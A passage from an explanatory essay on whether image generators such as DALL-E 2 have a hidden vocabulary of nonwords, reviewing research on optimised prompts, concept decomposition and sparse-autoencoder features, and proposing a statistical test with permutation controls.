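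Kim and colleagues multiply by P(T) again, using a language model to propose words one at a time and CLIP's score to decide which to keep. With LLaVA-1.5 as the language model and 32 tokens, the readable prompts scored 0.718 on everyday photos, against 0.685 for PEZ, and also scored higher on web images and AI-generated art. Kim and colleagues claim the best results on all four collections, but in their own figures PEZ scored higher on celebrity portraits, 0.62 to 0.55. Without LLaVA-1.5, their 32-token prompts scored slightly below PEZ's on three collections and well below on the portraits. So readable prompts can usually do about as well as strange ones, and most of the strangeness comes from an objective that ignores readability.

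Other recent work on image generators supports the same conclusion. *POET* (2025) searched for a prompt describing what a set of generated pictures had in common, rounding to real tokens at every step much as PEZ does. The resulting prompts were mostly readable, with a few gibberish words, and the readable words ("apostle", "beard", "manuscript") named features the pictures shared. *EDITOR* (2025) obtained coherent prompts by a different method. According to *Dual Inversion*, it starts from an automatic caption, optimises the embeddings, and uses a separate model to turn them back into text.

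### Accident or feature

An unreadable string may work only because the search found a weak spot in the model, and not because of anything the model learned. Or the string could carry information in a form that the model has learned to use but people can't read. If the second explanation were true of "Apoploe vesrreaitais", it would preserve part of the hidden-vocabulary idea. Almost all of the evidence on this question comes from language models.

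*RLPrompt* (2022) borrowed the phrase "secret language" from Daras and Dimakis and applied it to language model prompts such as "imentariesariesaryary", which gave 80% accuracy when the model RoBERTa-large sorted news stories into four categories. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model also sees the story, so the string only has to help it sort and need not mean anything. In Wen and colleagues' tests on the same news collection, GPT-2 Large reached 58% with no added prompt.

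Melamed and McCabe (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, set a harder target. They looked for unintelligible prompts that make a language model behave as it does after a particular natural prompt. Their measure of the difference between an original prompt p* and its "twin" p uses n continuations d that the model writes after the original:

difference = (1/n) Σ [ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ]

If the model gives one continuation a probability of 0.02 after the original prompt and 0.01 after the twin, that continuation adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the sum. A difference of zero means the two prompts have the same effect. Many natural prompts had close twins, and the twins also worked on other models.

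Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the strongest case that such strings carry usable information. For a natural text S, they searched for a string x from which several models M could recover S, under several instructions t such as a request to translate x into plain language:

S′ = argmax over x of Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t)

The search began with the words of S in shuffled order and some exclamation marks. It used gradients to pick promising replacement tokens, tried candidates that differed from the current string by one token, kept the best one, and repeated. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Vicuna, guided the search.

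The researchers then gave the strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, with questions in ordinary English. One set was about invented entities, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. The other had 100 fairly easy arithmetic problems.

| Version of the text | Invented entities | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Unnatural | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 0.54 | 0.27 |

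The models recovered 82.0% of their original accuracy on the first set and 61.6% on the second. Shuffling the words and inserting symbols without the search left 55% and 30% (bottom row), so the search added roughly 27 and 31 percentage points. That is a large gain, but the search started from text that still contained all the original words.

The searched strings keep many of those words too. A problem about starfish still contains "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and several of the numbers, surrounded by fragments of code and German. Duan and colleagues removed one token at a time and found that tokens from the original text mostly mattered more than the others. They also acknowledge that the results were much worse when they excluded the original tokens from the search. The models seem to pick out the relevant words and infer how they fit together, with help from the question. This ability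 is learned, so "feature" is a fair description, but the title suggests something more exotic than reading damaged English.

A training experiment supports the same modest reading. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers whose instructions had been replaced with unnatural versions. Llama-3-70B then scored 0.748 on a collection of standard tests, compared with 0.760 after training on natural instructions and 0.627 after training on random tokens. The unnatural instructions evidently contained something useful for training that random tokens did not.

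Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, took optimised prompts apart and came to a position between the two camps. They searched for ten-token prompts that made a language model produce a given continuation, and then deleted, replaced and reordered the tokens. Their main results are for 208 prompts on the model Pythia-6.9B:

- In 73% of the prompts, they could delete at least one token without changing the continuation. The search had to fill ten places, so some tokens were probably just padding.
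- The last token was almost impossible to remove or replace, and it often led naturally into the continuation.
- Some of the other tokens were fillers that unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, as "Irish" is to "Ireland".

In some cases, replacing a keyword changed the output in a sensible way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one garbled prompt changed the output from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". The tendency is weak overall. Among cases where one word of the output changed, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the original token. Still, it suggests that a garbled prompt's effect comes partly from its individual tokens rather than only from the whole string.

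The researchers got similar results with natural prompts, from which they could remove 61% of the tokens on average and still get the same continuation. They conclude that optimised prompts exploit how language models process text in general, which makes them neither a private language nor a fluke.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found more signs that unreadable prompts are accidental. Optimised prompts contained more tokens that were rare in the training data. The researchers suggest that models have learned too little about some of these tokens, which would make the tokens easier for a search to exploit. A simple classifier could also tell optimised from natural prompts by a few of the model's activations, even though the two kinds of prompt had similar effects. The researchers expected that setting the most distinctive activations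 to zero would disturb the model's response to optimised prompts more, but in most layers it disturbed the response to both kinds about equally. So although the activations differ, there is little evidence that optimised prompts depend on a separate mechanism.

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that are readable but irrelevant to the task. A language model generated instructions about tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task. The search then kept the highest-scoring ones and varied them. With Qwen3.5-27B, the resulting prompts averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for a method that optimises relevant instructions and 60.1% for the best general-purpose prompt. On the three smaller models, they scored about the same as the best alternatives.

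These prompts transferred poorly. OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% on arithmetic problems with a prompt that Batorski and colleagues found for it. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored only 37.8% with the same prompt, compared with 53.2% with one found for Qwen. Duan and colleagues' search, which seemed to give the opposite result, had a different aim. It selected strings from which two models could recover a particular text, whereas Batorski and colleagues selected any prompt that raised one model's score on one benchmark. Such a prompt need not carry any content that another model could use.

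They also tried gibberish prompts, which kept only a little English to fix the format of the answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish and 54.4% with the readable irrelevant prompts. When the aim was to make the model always choose option A, the readable prompts succeeded 99.7% of the time and gibberish only 56.7%. Gibberish could shift the model's general behaviour but was bad at producing one specific result. (The improvement in accuracy may partly come from the formatting instructions, which the gibberish prompts shared.)

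### How far the evidence reaches DALL-E 2

The percentages from language models don't apply to image generators. A model such as GPT-4o can use a question to reconstruct a scrambled text, but DALL-E 2's text encoder gets no question and learned only to match captions with pictures. The importance of the last token also has no clear counterpart in image generators, because they don't continue the prompt.

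The role of recognisable words is more likely to carry over, because it appears in both kinds of model. PEZ prompts for pictures contained words such as "campfire", and the garbled texts that worked on language models kept many of their original words. The bird string has no whole words, but it does have pieces of bird names, and Millière's hand-made hybrids show that pieces can be enough. If those pieces are why the string worked, its embedding lay near "bird" because of something CLIP had learned about spelling. Daras and Dimakis's conjecture would then be right about the string's position but wrong to suggest that its origin was adversarial.

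PEZ could help separate these possibilities by searching for a bird prompt while excluding every token that occurs in a word for a bird, including Latin names and words in other languages. If the search still found short strings that reliably produced birds, it would show that a string can be close to birds in an image generator's embedding space without containing pieces of words for them. If it mostly failed, as the search did when Duan and colleagues excluded the original tokens, the explanation from pieces of words would be much better supported. None of the image-generator studies described here ran this search.

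## The view that the vocabulary lies in the activations, not in strings

If "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced images of birds because its embedding lay near that of "bird", DALL-E 2 may have had a stable concept of birds rather than a stable meaning for the string. On this view, an image generator has a lasting set of concepts, which it represents as features in its activations. The word "bird", a Latin family name, a misspelling and a piece of gibberish that happens to work would all activate the same bird feature, without any of them being a secret word.

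This view is compatible with most of the other explanations, because those explain how a string leads to a concept. It adds that there is a definite concept, that someone with white-box access can find it, and that changing it changes the picture. Researchers can test this by switching a feature on or off and looking at what the generator draws.

### Neurons that respond to a concept in any form

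The earliest evidence comes from CLIP, a year before DALL-E 2. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined single neurons in CLIP's image encoder. A neuron computes one number for each input, so it is the simplest candidate for a feature. The best-known example, neuron 244 in the next-to-last layer of a mid-sized CLIP model, responds to photos and drawings of Spider-Man and spiders, and to pictures of the written word "spider". A person-detecting neuron in an older vision network responded to photos of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

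Daras and Dimakis claimed a link between the letters in a picture and a concept, and CLIP's image encoder has such a link for real words. OpenAI's research summary, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Activating this neuron can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

Other neurons respond to parts of words. The response of one depends roughly on how many letter changes separate a string from "-ing", and Goh and colleagues suspect that such neurons help CLIP represent text it can't fully read. Gibberish in a picture could therefore leave a trace in the picture's embedding. But these neurons are in the image encoder, and typed prompts go through the text encoder, so they don't explain why typing the bird string produced birds.

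People supplied the labels for all these neurons after looking at hundreds of pictures and words. In a sample of 50, the researchers judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and 6% made no sense to them. They tested one label more carefully by sorting about 650 pictures by hand. More than 90% of the pictures that activated the "Donald Trump" neuron most strongly were related to him. The neuron also responded more weakly to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, so the label describes its strongest activations well but not its whole range.

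The neurons aren't a complete vocabulary of CLIP's concepts either. Most people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own, and Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found one in every CLIP model. CLIP can often tell that a photo comes from San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that the information lies in a direction across many neurons or in something more complicated.

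A neuron might respond to spiders without influencing what the network does next. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) tested for this influence in a different kind of system, a language model that wrote captions for images. It reports that adjusting such neurons could remove concepts from the captions.

### A concept as a weighted sum of tokens

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, looked for concepts in Stable Diffusion. Despite the title, their hidden language consists of ordinary tokens. Their method, Conceptor, rewrites a concept as a weighted sum of the embeddings of 50 tokens from the text encoder's list:

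w* = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₅₀w₅₀, with no α below zero

It finds the weights as follows:

1. Stable Diffusion draws 100 pictures of the concept, for example from the prompt "a snake".
2. A small network reads the embedding of each of the roughly 50,000 tokens and gives it a weight.
3. Training adjusts the small network until the weighted sum, used in place of the word, helps Stable Diffusion remove noise from the 100 pictures as well as possible.
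4. The 50 tokens with the largest weights become the decomposition.

Step 3 uses the same training error as textual inversion, but textual inversion accepts any point in embedding space, while this method combines only known tokens. A second term in the training objective, 0.001 × (1 − cos(w*, w_all)), keeps the 50-token sum close to w_all, the sum over the whole list. Without this term, much of the meaning could be spread across thousands of small weights that step 4 discards.

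The researchers then worked out which of the 50 tokens mattered for a single picture. They removed one token, regenerated the picture from the same initial noise, and used CLIP to compare the two versions. If the similarity stayed above 95 out of 100, they left the token out and tried the next. For example, if removing "green" left a snake picture at 98 but removing "twisted" lowered it to 80 (invented numbers), they would drop "green" and keep "twisted". For one of their snake pictures, this left two tokens, "twisted" and "gecko".

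Other decompositions were less like descriptions. The one for a picture of a construction crane included "stork", and reducing that token's weight changed the structure of the machine. Stable Diffusion had apparently used both senses of "crane" in one object, much as DALL-E 2 drew both senses of "bat" in one picture. The decomposition for a picture of "a president" included "Trump", and without that token the man looked more like Barack Obama.

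Chefer and colleagues tested the method on 188 concepts by redrawing pictures from the same noise with the weighted sum in place of the word. The average CLIP similarity to the originals was 86.2, compared with 79.1 for prompts from PEZ and 78.7 for a caption from BLIP-2, a model that describes images. On FID, where lower is better, Conceptor scored 9.8 and PEZ 18.2. Two sets of Stable Diffusion's own pictures of these concepts were 7.1 apart, so the best realistic score was about 7. In a user study, 70% of the 160 responses said Conceptor's list best captured the pictures, while 26.9% chose the caption and 3.1% the PEZ prompt.

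The comparison is somewhat unfair to PEZ, which has to produce a prompt that someone can type. Conceptor can adjust 50 weights continuously, and a typed prompt can't include a weight such as 0.7 for "gecko". Still, mixtures of ordinary tokens came close to reproducing everything that Stable Diffusion drew for these concepts, which counts against a need for secret words.

It is more doubtful that w* shows how the model represents a concept internally, as the researchers say it does. The weighted sum replaces a word in the prompt before the text encoder runs, so it is a mixture of inputs that leads to the same pictures. The network might process the word "snake" quite differently from a mixture of "twisted" and "gecko".

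Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens also change their meaning with context. "Link" alone produced the video game character of that name, but as part of the decomposition of "bridge" it added a solid connection across the picture. In some decompositions, a token has no visible effect. The decomposition of "journalist" included "jews", which the researchers present as a hidden bias. They may be right, but if a token has no visible effect on the pictures, it is hard to tell a bias in the generator from a by-product of the fitting.

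### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder works on the activations between prompt and picture, so it avoids the problem of describing only inputs. It also doesn't need a list of candidate words. It learns a list of directions f₁, f₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ h′ = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

The number s₁ is the strength of feature 1 in this activation, and most of the strengths are zero. (The full version also adds a constant.) Training looks for the directions and strengths that minimise, over many activations,

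‖h − h′‖² + λ × (number of strengths that aren't zero)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rewritten version. The second part is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how large that penalty is for an extra feature.

Suppose that an activation is (3, 4), that λ is 0.1, and that the list contains the directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The autoencoder could rewrite the activation in several ways:

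| Sum | Result | Squared error | Features used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) | (3, 4) | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 × (0, 1) | (0, 4) | 9 | 1 | 9.1 |

The single direction (0.6, 0.8) is therefore the better choice under the formula. If activations like this one occur mainly when the generator draws birds, someone may label that direction "bird", but nothing in the formula refers to birds or to meaning. Researchers hope that the directions that describe activations with the fewest features also turn out to be ones people can interpret.

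The toy list has three directions for activations with only two numbers, and real lists also have more directions than each activation has numbers. Researchers think networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap, which works as long as only a few are active at once. This would explain why some of CLIP's neurons respond to several unrelated things.

A program can't easily minimise a count. Some autoencoders penalise the total size of the strengths instead (the L1 penalty), and others keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero (TopK).

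### Switching features on and off

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that can draw a picture in one step. Its drawing network has 11 blocks that take in information from the prompt. The researchers chose the four most influential and learned 5,120 features for each, using activations from 1.5 million prompts. Each picture supplied 256 positions, which gave 384 million examples per block.

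To switch a feature on, they added its direction to the activations:

h_new = h + a × f

A positive value of a strengthens the feature, and a negative value weakens or removes it. The researchers could do this across the whole picture or only in a region they marked by hand.

One prompt asked for a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. In a block that mostly influenced composition, switching off one feature removed the umbrellas and tents, another removed the chains of lights, and a third changed the type of suit. Features in a later block changed colours, lighting and textures, mostly within the marked region. A third block added local details, and the fourth had effects too subtle to describe easily.

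The closest counterpart to typing a word by itself was an experiment with an empty prompt. The researchers turned off every feature in the composition block except one and generated a picture with SDXL Turbo. They then compared the picture with the feature's label, which GPT-4o had written after looking at other pictures that activated the feature. The generated pictures fitted their labels nearly as well as the pictures that activated each feature most. Their average CLIP similarity to the label was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the most strongly activating pictures and 0.12 for random ones.

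The labels were less reliable in the other direction. Surkov and colleagues took the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each label and counted how often the feature became active anywhere in the picture. The average was 60%, compared with 6% for the random baseline. If a feature labelled "eyewear" stays inactive in four out of ten pictures from prompts about glasses, the label may be wrong, the concept may have several features, or the generator may have left out the glasses. GPT-4o's labels for the other three blocks were so poor that the researchers didn't use them.

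They also transferred features between two pictures generated from nearly the same prompt, such as one with a pig and one with a bunny. In eight of nine kinds of edit, this gave a better trade-off between making the change and preserving the rest of the picture than two simpler methods, transferring single neurons or whole activations. The exception was deleting an object, which sometimes only moved it elsewhere. But transferring whole activations was also highly effective, so a causal effect doesn't by itself show that the autoencoder has found the right features.

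A feature can also seem to do nothing because of how it was added. At each step, standard Stable Diffusion XL runs once with the prompt and once without it, then amplifies the difference between the two results. When the researchers added a "tiger texture" feature to both passes, the effects cancelled out and no tiger texture appeared, even at double strength. When they added it only to the pass with the prompt, the texture appeared.

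That feature came from an autoencoder trained on SDXL Turbo, so it kept its effect in the model Turbo derives from. It also worked on a pirate's face and on a cat. Features behave like words in that they have a fairly stable effect, keep it in different pictures, and combine with other features. They lack the fourth property of a hidden vocabulary, because they don't appear as text in the generator's pictures and nobody can type them into a prompt.

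### When the concepts appear during denoising

A single-step generator can't show how concepts develop as a picture emerges from noise. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied this in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* by running Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps. They took activations from three blocks in the middle of the drawing network at the first, middle and last steps, and trained a separate autoencoder with 5,120 features for each combination of block and step.

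They labelled the features by comparing them with object outlines, instead of using a language model to guess the labels. Software outlined the objects in pictures from 40,000 prompts, and a feature got the label "dog" if the area where it was active overlapped enough with the outline of a dog. The overlap is the area the two shapes share divided by the total area they cover, and the threshold was 0.5. If two shapes of 100 pixels share 60, they cover 140 in total, so their overlap is 60/140, or 0.43, which is too low. This method leaves less room for imaginative labels, but it can only find concepts that correspond to objects with outlines.

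Using these labels, the researchers predicted from the activations where each object named in a new prompt would appear. At the first step, when the generator's own estimate of the picture still showed nothing recognisable, the overlap between predicted and actual areas averaged about 0.26, which is far from an exact outline but enough for a rough layout. The predictions improved until about the middle step and then levelled off.

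The team then tested whether the features caused the layout. For each of ten objects, including a bird, they strengthened the object's features in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere. In a second test, with 1,000 prompts, they switched on features for a cartoon look, a beach scene or a painting across the whole picture.

| Step | Object in the chosen quarter | Style change counted as a success | Visual change to the picture |
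|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Last | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Placing the object at random would succeed 25% of the time. The last column gives LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. At the first step, the features controlled where things went, and trying to change the style mostly rearranged the scene. By the middle step, the layout was largely settled, but the style could still be changed.

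The 80% is strong evidence that these features cause something specific. The style percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because any increase in CLIP similarity to the target style counted as a success, and a change unrelated to the style would presumably increase it about half the time. The differences between the steps may also partly reflect the settings, since Tinaz and colleagues used a strength of 4,000 for moving objects at the first step but only 400 at the middle one. However, the pictures at the middle step were already distorted, so more strength might not have helped.

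These results all concern the drawing stage. They show that a generator has something like a bird feature that can place a bird in a picture, but they don't show which strings activate it. A nonword has its first effect earlier, in the text encoder, where Kim and Ghadiyaram have also trained autoencoders, according to Tinaz and colleagues.

### Finding the feature for a given word

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a vocabulary lookup for SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two single-step generators that use the newer diffusion transformer design. They trained 150 autoencoders, one for every combination of two generators, five layers, three types of autoencoder and five ways of preparing the activations. One of their examples is feature 14,976, so at least some of these autoencoders have many more features than the 5,120 in the earlier studies.

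For each feature, they collected the 64 image patches that activated it most, each from a different picture, instead of writing a label. They embedded the patches with SigLIP 2, a pair of encoders similar in purpose to CLIP, and averaged the embeddings, giving more weight to patches with stronger activations. A user can then type "red dress", and the system finds the feature whose average embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the embedding of that text.

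The plain lookup often found a feature for dresses in general. Subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and searching with the difference worked better. For example, suppose "dress" had the embedding (1, 0) and "red dress" had (0.8, 0.6). A dress feature at (1, 0) would have a cosine of 0.8 with "red dress", while a redness feature at (0, 1) would have only 0.6. The difference between the two embeddings is (−0.2, 0.6), which has a cosine of about −0.32 with the dress feature and 0.95 with the redness feature.

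The researchers switched on the selected feature inside the object's outline and left the prompt and initial noise unchanged. Across 1,000 test cases, the subtracted query produced larger changes towards the requested appearance than the plain one. At best, a single feature achieved 86% of the gain from a comparison method that used the activations of both the original and the desired picture. This figure is optimistic because the researchers tried several strengths and chose the best one for each case. In one example, doubling the strength brought no further gain on the target but nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture.

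The lookup shifts the guesswork in labelling to SigLIP 2, which picks out what a set of patches has in common. But anyone can inspect the patches, and the switch provides a separate check. Xu and colleagues stress that interpreting a feature doesn't establish that it can control the picture. Their survey of the 150 autoencoders showed that a list could reconstruct the activations very well while using few of its entries, and that many features could lack enough patches for a lookup. A good score on the training objective is therefore weak evidence for a rich vocabulary.

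### A fact about the model or about the tool

A more serious problem for the idea of a fixed vocabulary is that many of the features an autoencoder finds depend on its random seed, which sets the starting values of its weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same language model and changed only the seed. With about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found this dependence on the seed in three language models, on two datasets and with several types of autoencoder.

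This can happen because different lists can describe the same activations about equally well. One autoencoder might learn separate features for "bird" and "red", while another learns "red bird" and "brown bird". Both could reconstruct the activations for a picture of a red bird with little error, and the sparsity penalty might not clearly favour either. The seed then determines which list the autoencoder learns.

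The 30% figure may not apply to image generators, because their activations are different and the autoencoders used on them have had far fewer features. But there is some reason to expect a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity, and both Surkov's and Tinaz's teams used TopK.

Some features seem to come from the autoencoder rather than the image generator. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only in certain corners or along the edges, whatever the picture showed. They suspect that the autoencoder uses these to reduce its error when it detects too few meaningful concepts to fill its quota of k. For activations computed with a prompt, the features accounted for only 37% to 65% of the variation, depending on the block, the step and k. The rest could be noise, or concepts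 that the features don't capture.

A defender can reply that the generator draws the pictures, not the autoencoder. When researchers add a direction to the activations and a tiger's texture appears on a pirate, the generator has responded to that direction, whichever seed led them to it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the features are imaginary, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder's list of features is the model's own, because other directions would also have worked. Surkov and colleagues got strong effects by transferring whole activations without any list, and two autoencoders with different features for birds could both pass this test of adding a direction.

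Another reply is that lists of the same vocabulary often differ. Two lexicographers may disagree about whether "ice cream" should be one entry or two without disagreeing about English. If most of the features that differ between seeds reflect similar choices about how to divide concepts, the underlying concepts could be quite stable. The analogy is limited, though, because if two English dictionaries shared just 30% of their entries, people would doubt that both described English.

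Conceptor's results were more stable. When Chefer and colleagues repeated the decomposition with three different training sets and starting points, all three results shared 72% to 80% of the top ten tokens and 63% to 70% of the top 25. Chance can't explain this, because two random sets of ten tokens from 50,000 would share only about 0.002 tokens on average. But all three runs used the same list of tokens, whereas each autoencoder has to learn its own. The researchers also decided how many tokens to keep. On a subset of professions, similarity was 82.9 with ten tokens, 87.0 with fifty and 85.6 with a hundred, so even with Conceptor, the model doesn't fix the exact length of an entry.

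Findings that don't depend on a particular list of features are the most reliable evidence about the model itself. Tinaz and colleagues could read the rough layout from the first step in all three blocks, although each block had its own autoencoder. Retraining the autoencoders with a different seed would probably change many of the individual features without changing that result. Some direction for tiger texture would probably also appear in most good lists, even if its number and exact boundaries varied.

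Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. That seems right for image generators too. Researchers can locate and switch concepts in them, which is better evidence than anyone has produced for a vocabulary of nonwords. But "the model's vocabulary" suggests one definite list, and so far the number of entries and many of the entries depend on how researchers trained the autoencoder.

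## How to test whether a model has a hidden vocabulary

Researchers can test a feature by switching it on and seeing whether the picture changes. Nobody has run an equally direct test on the nonwords that Daras and Dimakis reported. Researchers could test each of the four properties of a hidden vocabulary with an experiment in which the data would have to contradict a null hypothesis (the assumption that there is no effect).

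| Property | Experiment | Null hypothesis | What a positive result counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same string, same concept | Draw many pictures from one string | The concept is no more common than in pictures from other nonwords | Luck, or one default picture for all nonwords |
| Works in different sentences | Put the string in ten sentences, and a real noun in the same ten | The string adds nothing that another nonword wouldn't | An effect that needs an otherwise empty prompt |
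| Strings combine | Put two strings around a verb in both orders, then replace each with another nonword | Swapping or replacing a string makes no difference | The English verb producing the scene |
| Drawn text matches typed text | Collect drawn strings for known topics and re-prompt them | The new pictures are unrelated to the original topic | Luck, selection, or strings that lie near a concept by accident |

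The last row deserves the most careful design, because only strings that the model itself draws can show that the vocabulary is its own.

### A worked design

The design below is an illustration, not a reported experiment, and its results are invented.

1. The researchers write down 20 topics that are easy to draw and hard to confuse, such as birds, bread, boats and umbrellas.
2. They enter "Two people talking about birds, with subtitles", and the same sentence for every other topic. They keep the first ten garbled strings per topic, in the order in which they appear.
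3. Someone who sees only the cropped lettering types it out.
4. They enter each of the 200 strings by itself and generate ten pictures from it, which makes 2,000 pictures.
5. A classifier looks at the ten pictures from one string and picks one of the 20 topics. It has no access to the string or to the original prompt.
6. The researchers count the strings for which the classifier picked the right topic.

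The speakers stay the same because "two farmers" and "two whales" in the original prompts were themselves hints. The lettering is cropped because a transcriber who can see carrots may read a "v" where someone else would read a "u". The researchers should also blur any lettering in the new pictures, or the classifier might read it. If the classifier is software, it shouldn't use the same encoder as the generator.

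A group of people can also serve as the classifier, as in the user study by Alper and Averbuch-Elor. The raw and adjusted success rates in that study differed greatly, so researchers should choose their analysis before they see the answers.

If the strings mean nothing, each has a 1 in 20 chance of a hit:

expected hits = 200 × 0.05 = 10

standard deviation = √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1

Luck alone would produce 16 or more hits about 4% of the time, and 20 or more about 0.3% of the time, by the same binomial calculation as for Daras and Dimakis's strings. The test counts strings, not pictures, because ten pictures from one string share a text embedding and tend to succeed or fail together.

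The test can detect a vocabulary even if most of the strings aren't words. Suppose that 20 of 200 strings are words that give their topic 90% of the time, and that the rest match only at the chance rate of 5%. The expected number of hits is 20 × 0.9 + 180 × 0.05 = 27, more than five standard deviations above the 10 expected by chance. If only one string in 50 is a word, the expected number falls to 13.4, and the test would usually miss the vocabulary. That case is realistic, since Daras and Dimakis reported that reliable strings were hard to find. Testing more strings would help, while making more pictures per string wouldn't help much. With 2,000 strings, the same sparse vocabulary would give about 134 hits, 3.5 standard deviations above the 100 expected by chance.

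### Unequal base rates and the permutation test

With exactly ten strings per topic, the expected total number of hits stays at 10 even if the classifier applies the label "birds" far too often, because the extra hits on bird strings make up for the hits lost on other topics. But the number of strings per topic will soon become unequal, since some topics will yield more legible text than others and the controls for spelling will remove some strings.

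Suppose that the researchers end up with 48 strings from prompts about birds and 8 from each of the other 19 topics. Suppose also that birds are common among the generator's default pictures, so the classifier says "birds" for 80 strings and gives other answers for the remaining 120. If the strings mean nothing, 48 out of 200 of the "birds" answers will fall on bird strings by chance, and 8 out of 200 of the other answers will fall on the right topic:

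expected hits = 80 × 48/200 + 120 × 8/200 = 19.2 + 4.8 = 24

Someone who compared 24 hits with the original 10 would report an effect of 4.5 standard deviations where there was none.

A permutation test avoids this mistake. The researchers keep the classifier's answer for each string but shuffle the topic labels among the strings, so that a string from the bread prompt might now have the label "boats". They count the hits again and repeat the shuffle thousands of times. The p-value, the probability of doing at least this well if the labels don't matter, is

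p = (1 + shuffles with at least as many hits as the real data) / (1 + all shuffles)

If 37 of 9,999 shuffles match or beat the real count, p is (37 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.0038. Every shuffle keeps the real data's 48 bird strings and 80 "birds" answers, so the shuffled counts centre on 24 and there is no need to estimate a base rate.

A plain shuffle still treats the 200 strings as independent, which they may not be. The generator might draw ten variants of one garbled word for a topic. In the extreme case, all ten strings for each topic get the same answer, and hits come in tens. Twenty hits then means only that two topics out of 20 came out right, which has a probability of about 26% by luck instead of 0.3%:

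1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.26

The researchers can allow for this by keeping the strings from each topic together and shuffling the 20 topic names among the groups. This is also a reason to use many topics, because five topics can be arranged in only 120 ways, so p could never go below about 0.008.

### When a significant result is trivial

Suppose the test gives 40 hits in 200. Luck is no longer a plausible explanation, but many of the hits might be misspellings, like the "waeles" that Benjamin Hilton got from the prompt about whales. A few dozen strings like that would produce a very small p-value even if the model had no hidden vocabulary.

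The simplest control is to drop strings that are spelled much like a relevant word. Closeness can be measured by edit distance, the fewest single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. "Waeles" is two edits from "whales", and "Vicootes" is seven from "vegetables". If we dropped every string whose distance was less than half the length of the longer word, we would remove "Waeles" and keep "Vicootes". The comparison list should include synonyms, translations and scientific names. Daras and Dimakis wondered whether their strings were misspelled foreign words and found none that were, but they don't describe how they searched.

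Edit distance misses some resemblances to real words. "Apoploe" is four edits from the bird family name "Apodidae", half that name's length, so it would stay in the test. A useful extra check is to ask a different group of people to guess the topics from the strings without seeing any pictures. If they also get 40 out of 200, the spelling alone is enough to explain the result. It would then be worth examining the strings whose topics people could guess only from the pictures.

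Pieces of real words need a different control, since a string can contain them without looking like any one word. Here the researchers shuffle the string's tokens and also try unrelated nonwords of the same length. The main explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Original string | Same tokens in a new order | Unrelated nonword of matched length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The string is a word | Concept appears | Base rate | Base rate |
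| Pieces of real words | Concept appears | Concept mostly appears | Base rate |
| One default picture | Concept appears | Concept appears | Concept appears |

The top two rows are harder to tell apart in practice because the order of the pieces can matter too, as it did when one of Millière's butterfly words gave mushrooms on DALL-E mini. A string that fails after shuffling therefore isn't necessarily a word. BPE may also split the shuffled text in new places, so researchers should check the split, or feed in the token numbers directly if they have the model on their own computer.

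The matched nonwords provide the base rate. They have to be nonwords rather than random character strings because Simonen and colleagues found that random strings often trigger default images in Midjourney. They also need the same screening as the strings under test. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* used 100 random pronounceable strings as controls, and the two most consistent were real names. "Gopis" are the milkmaids in stories about Krishna, and "Coxen" is part of the name of an Australian parrot.

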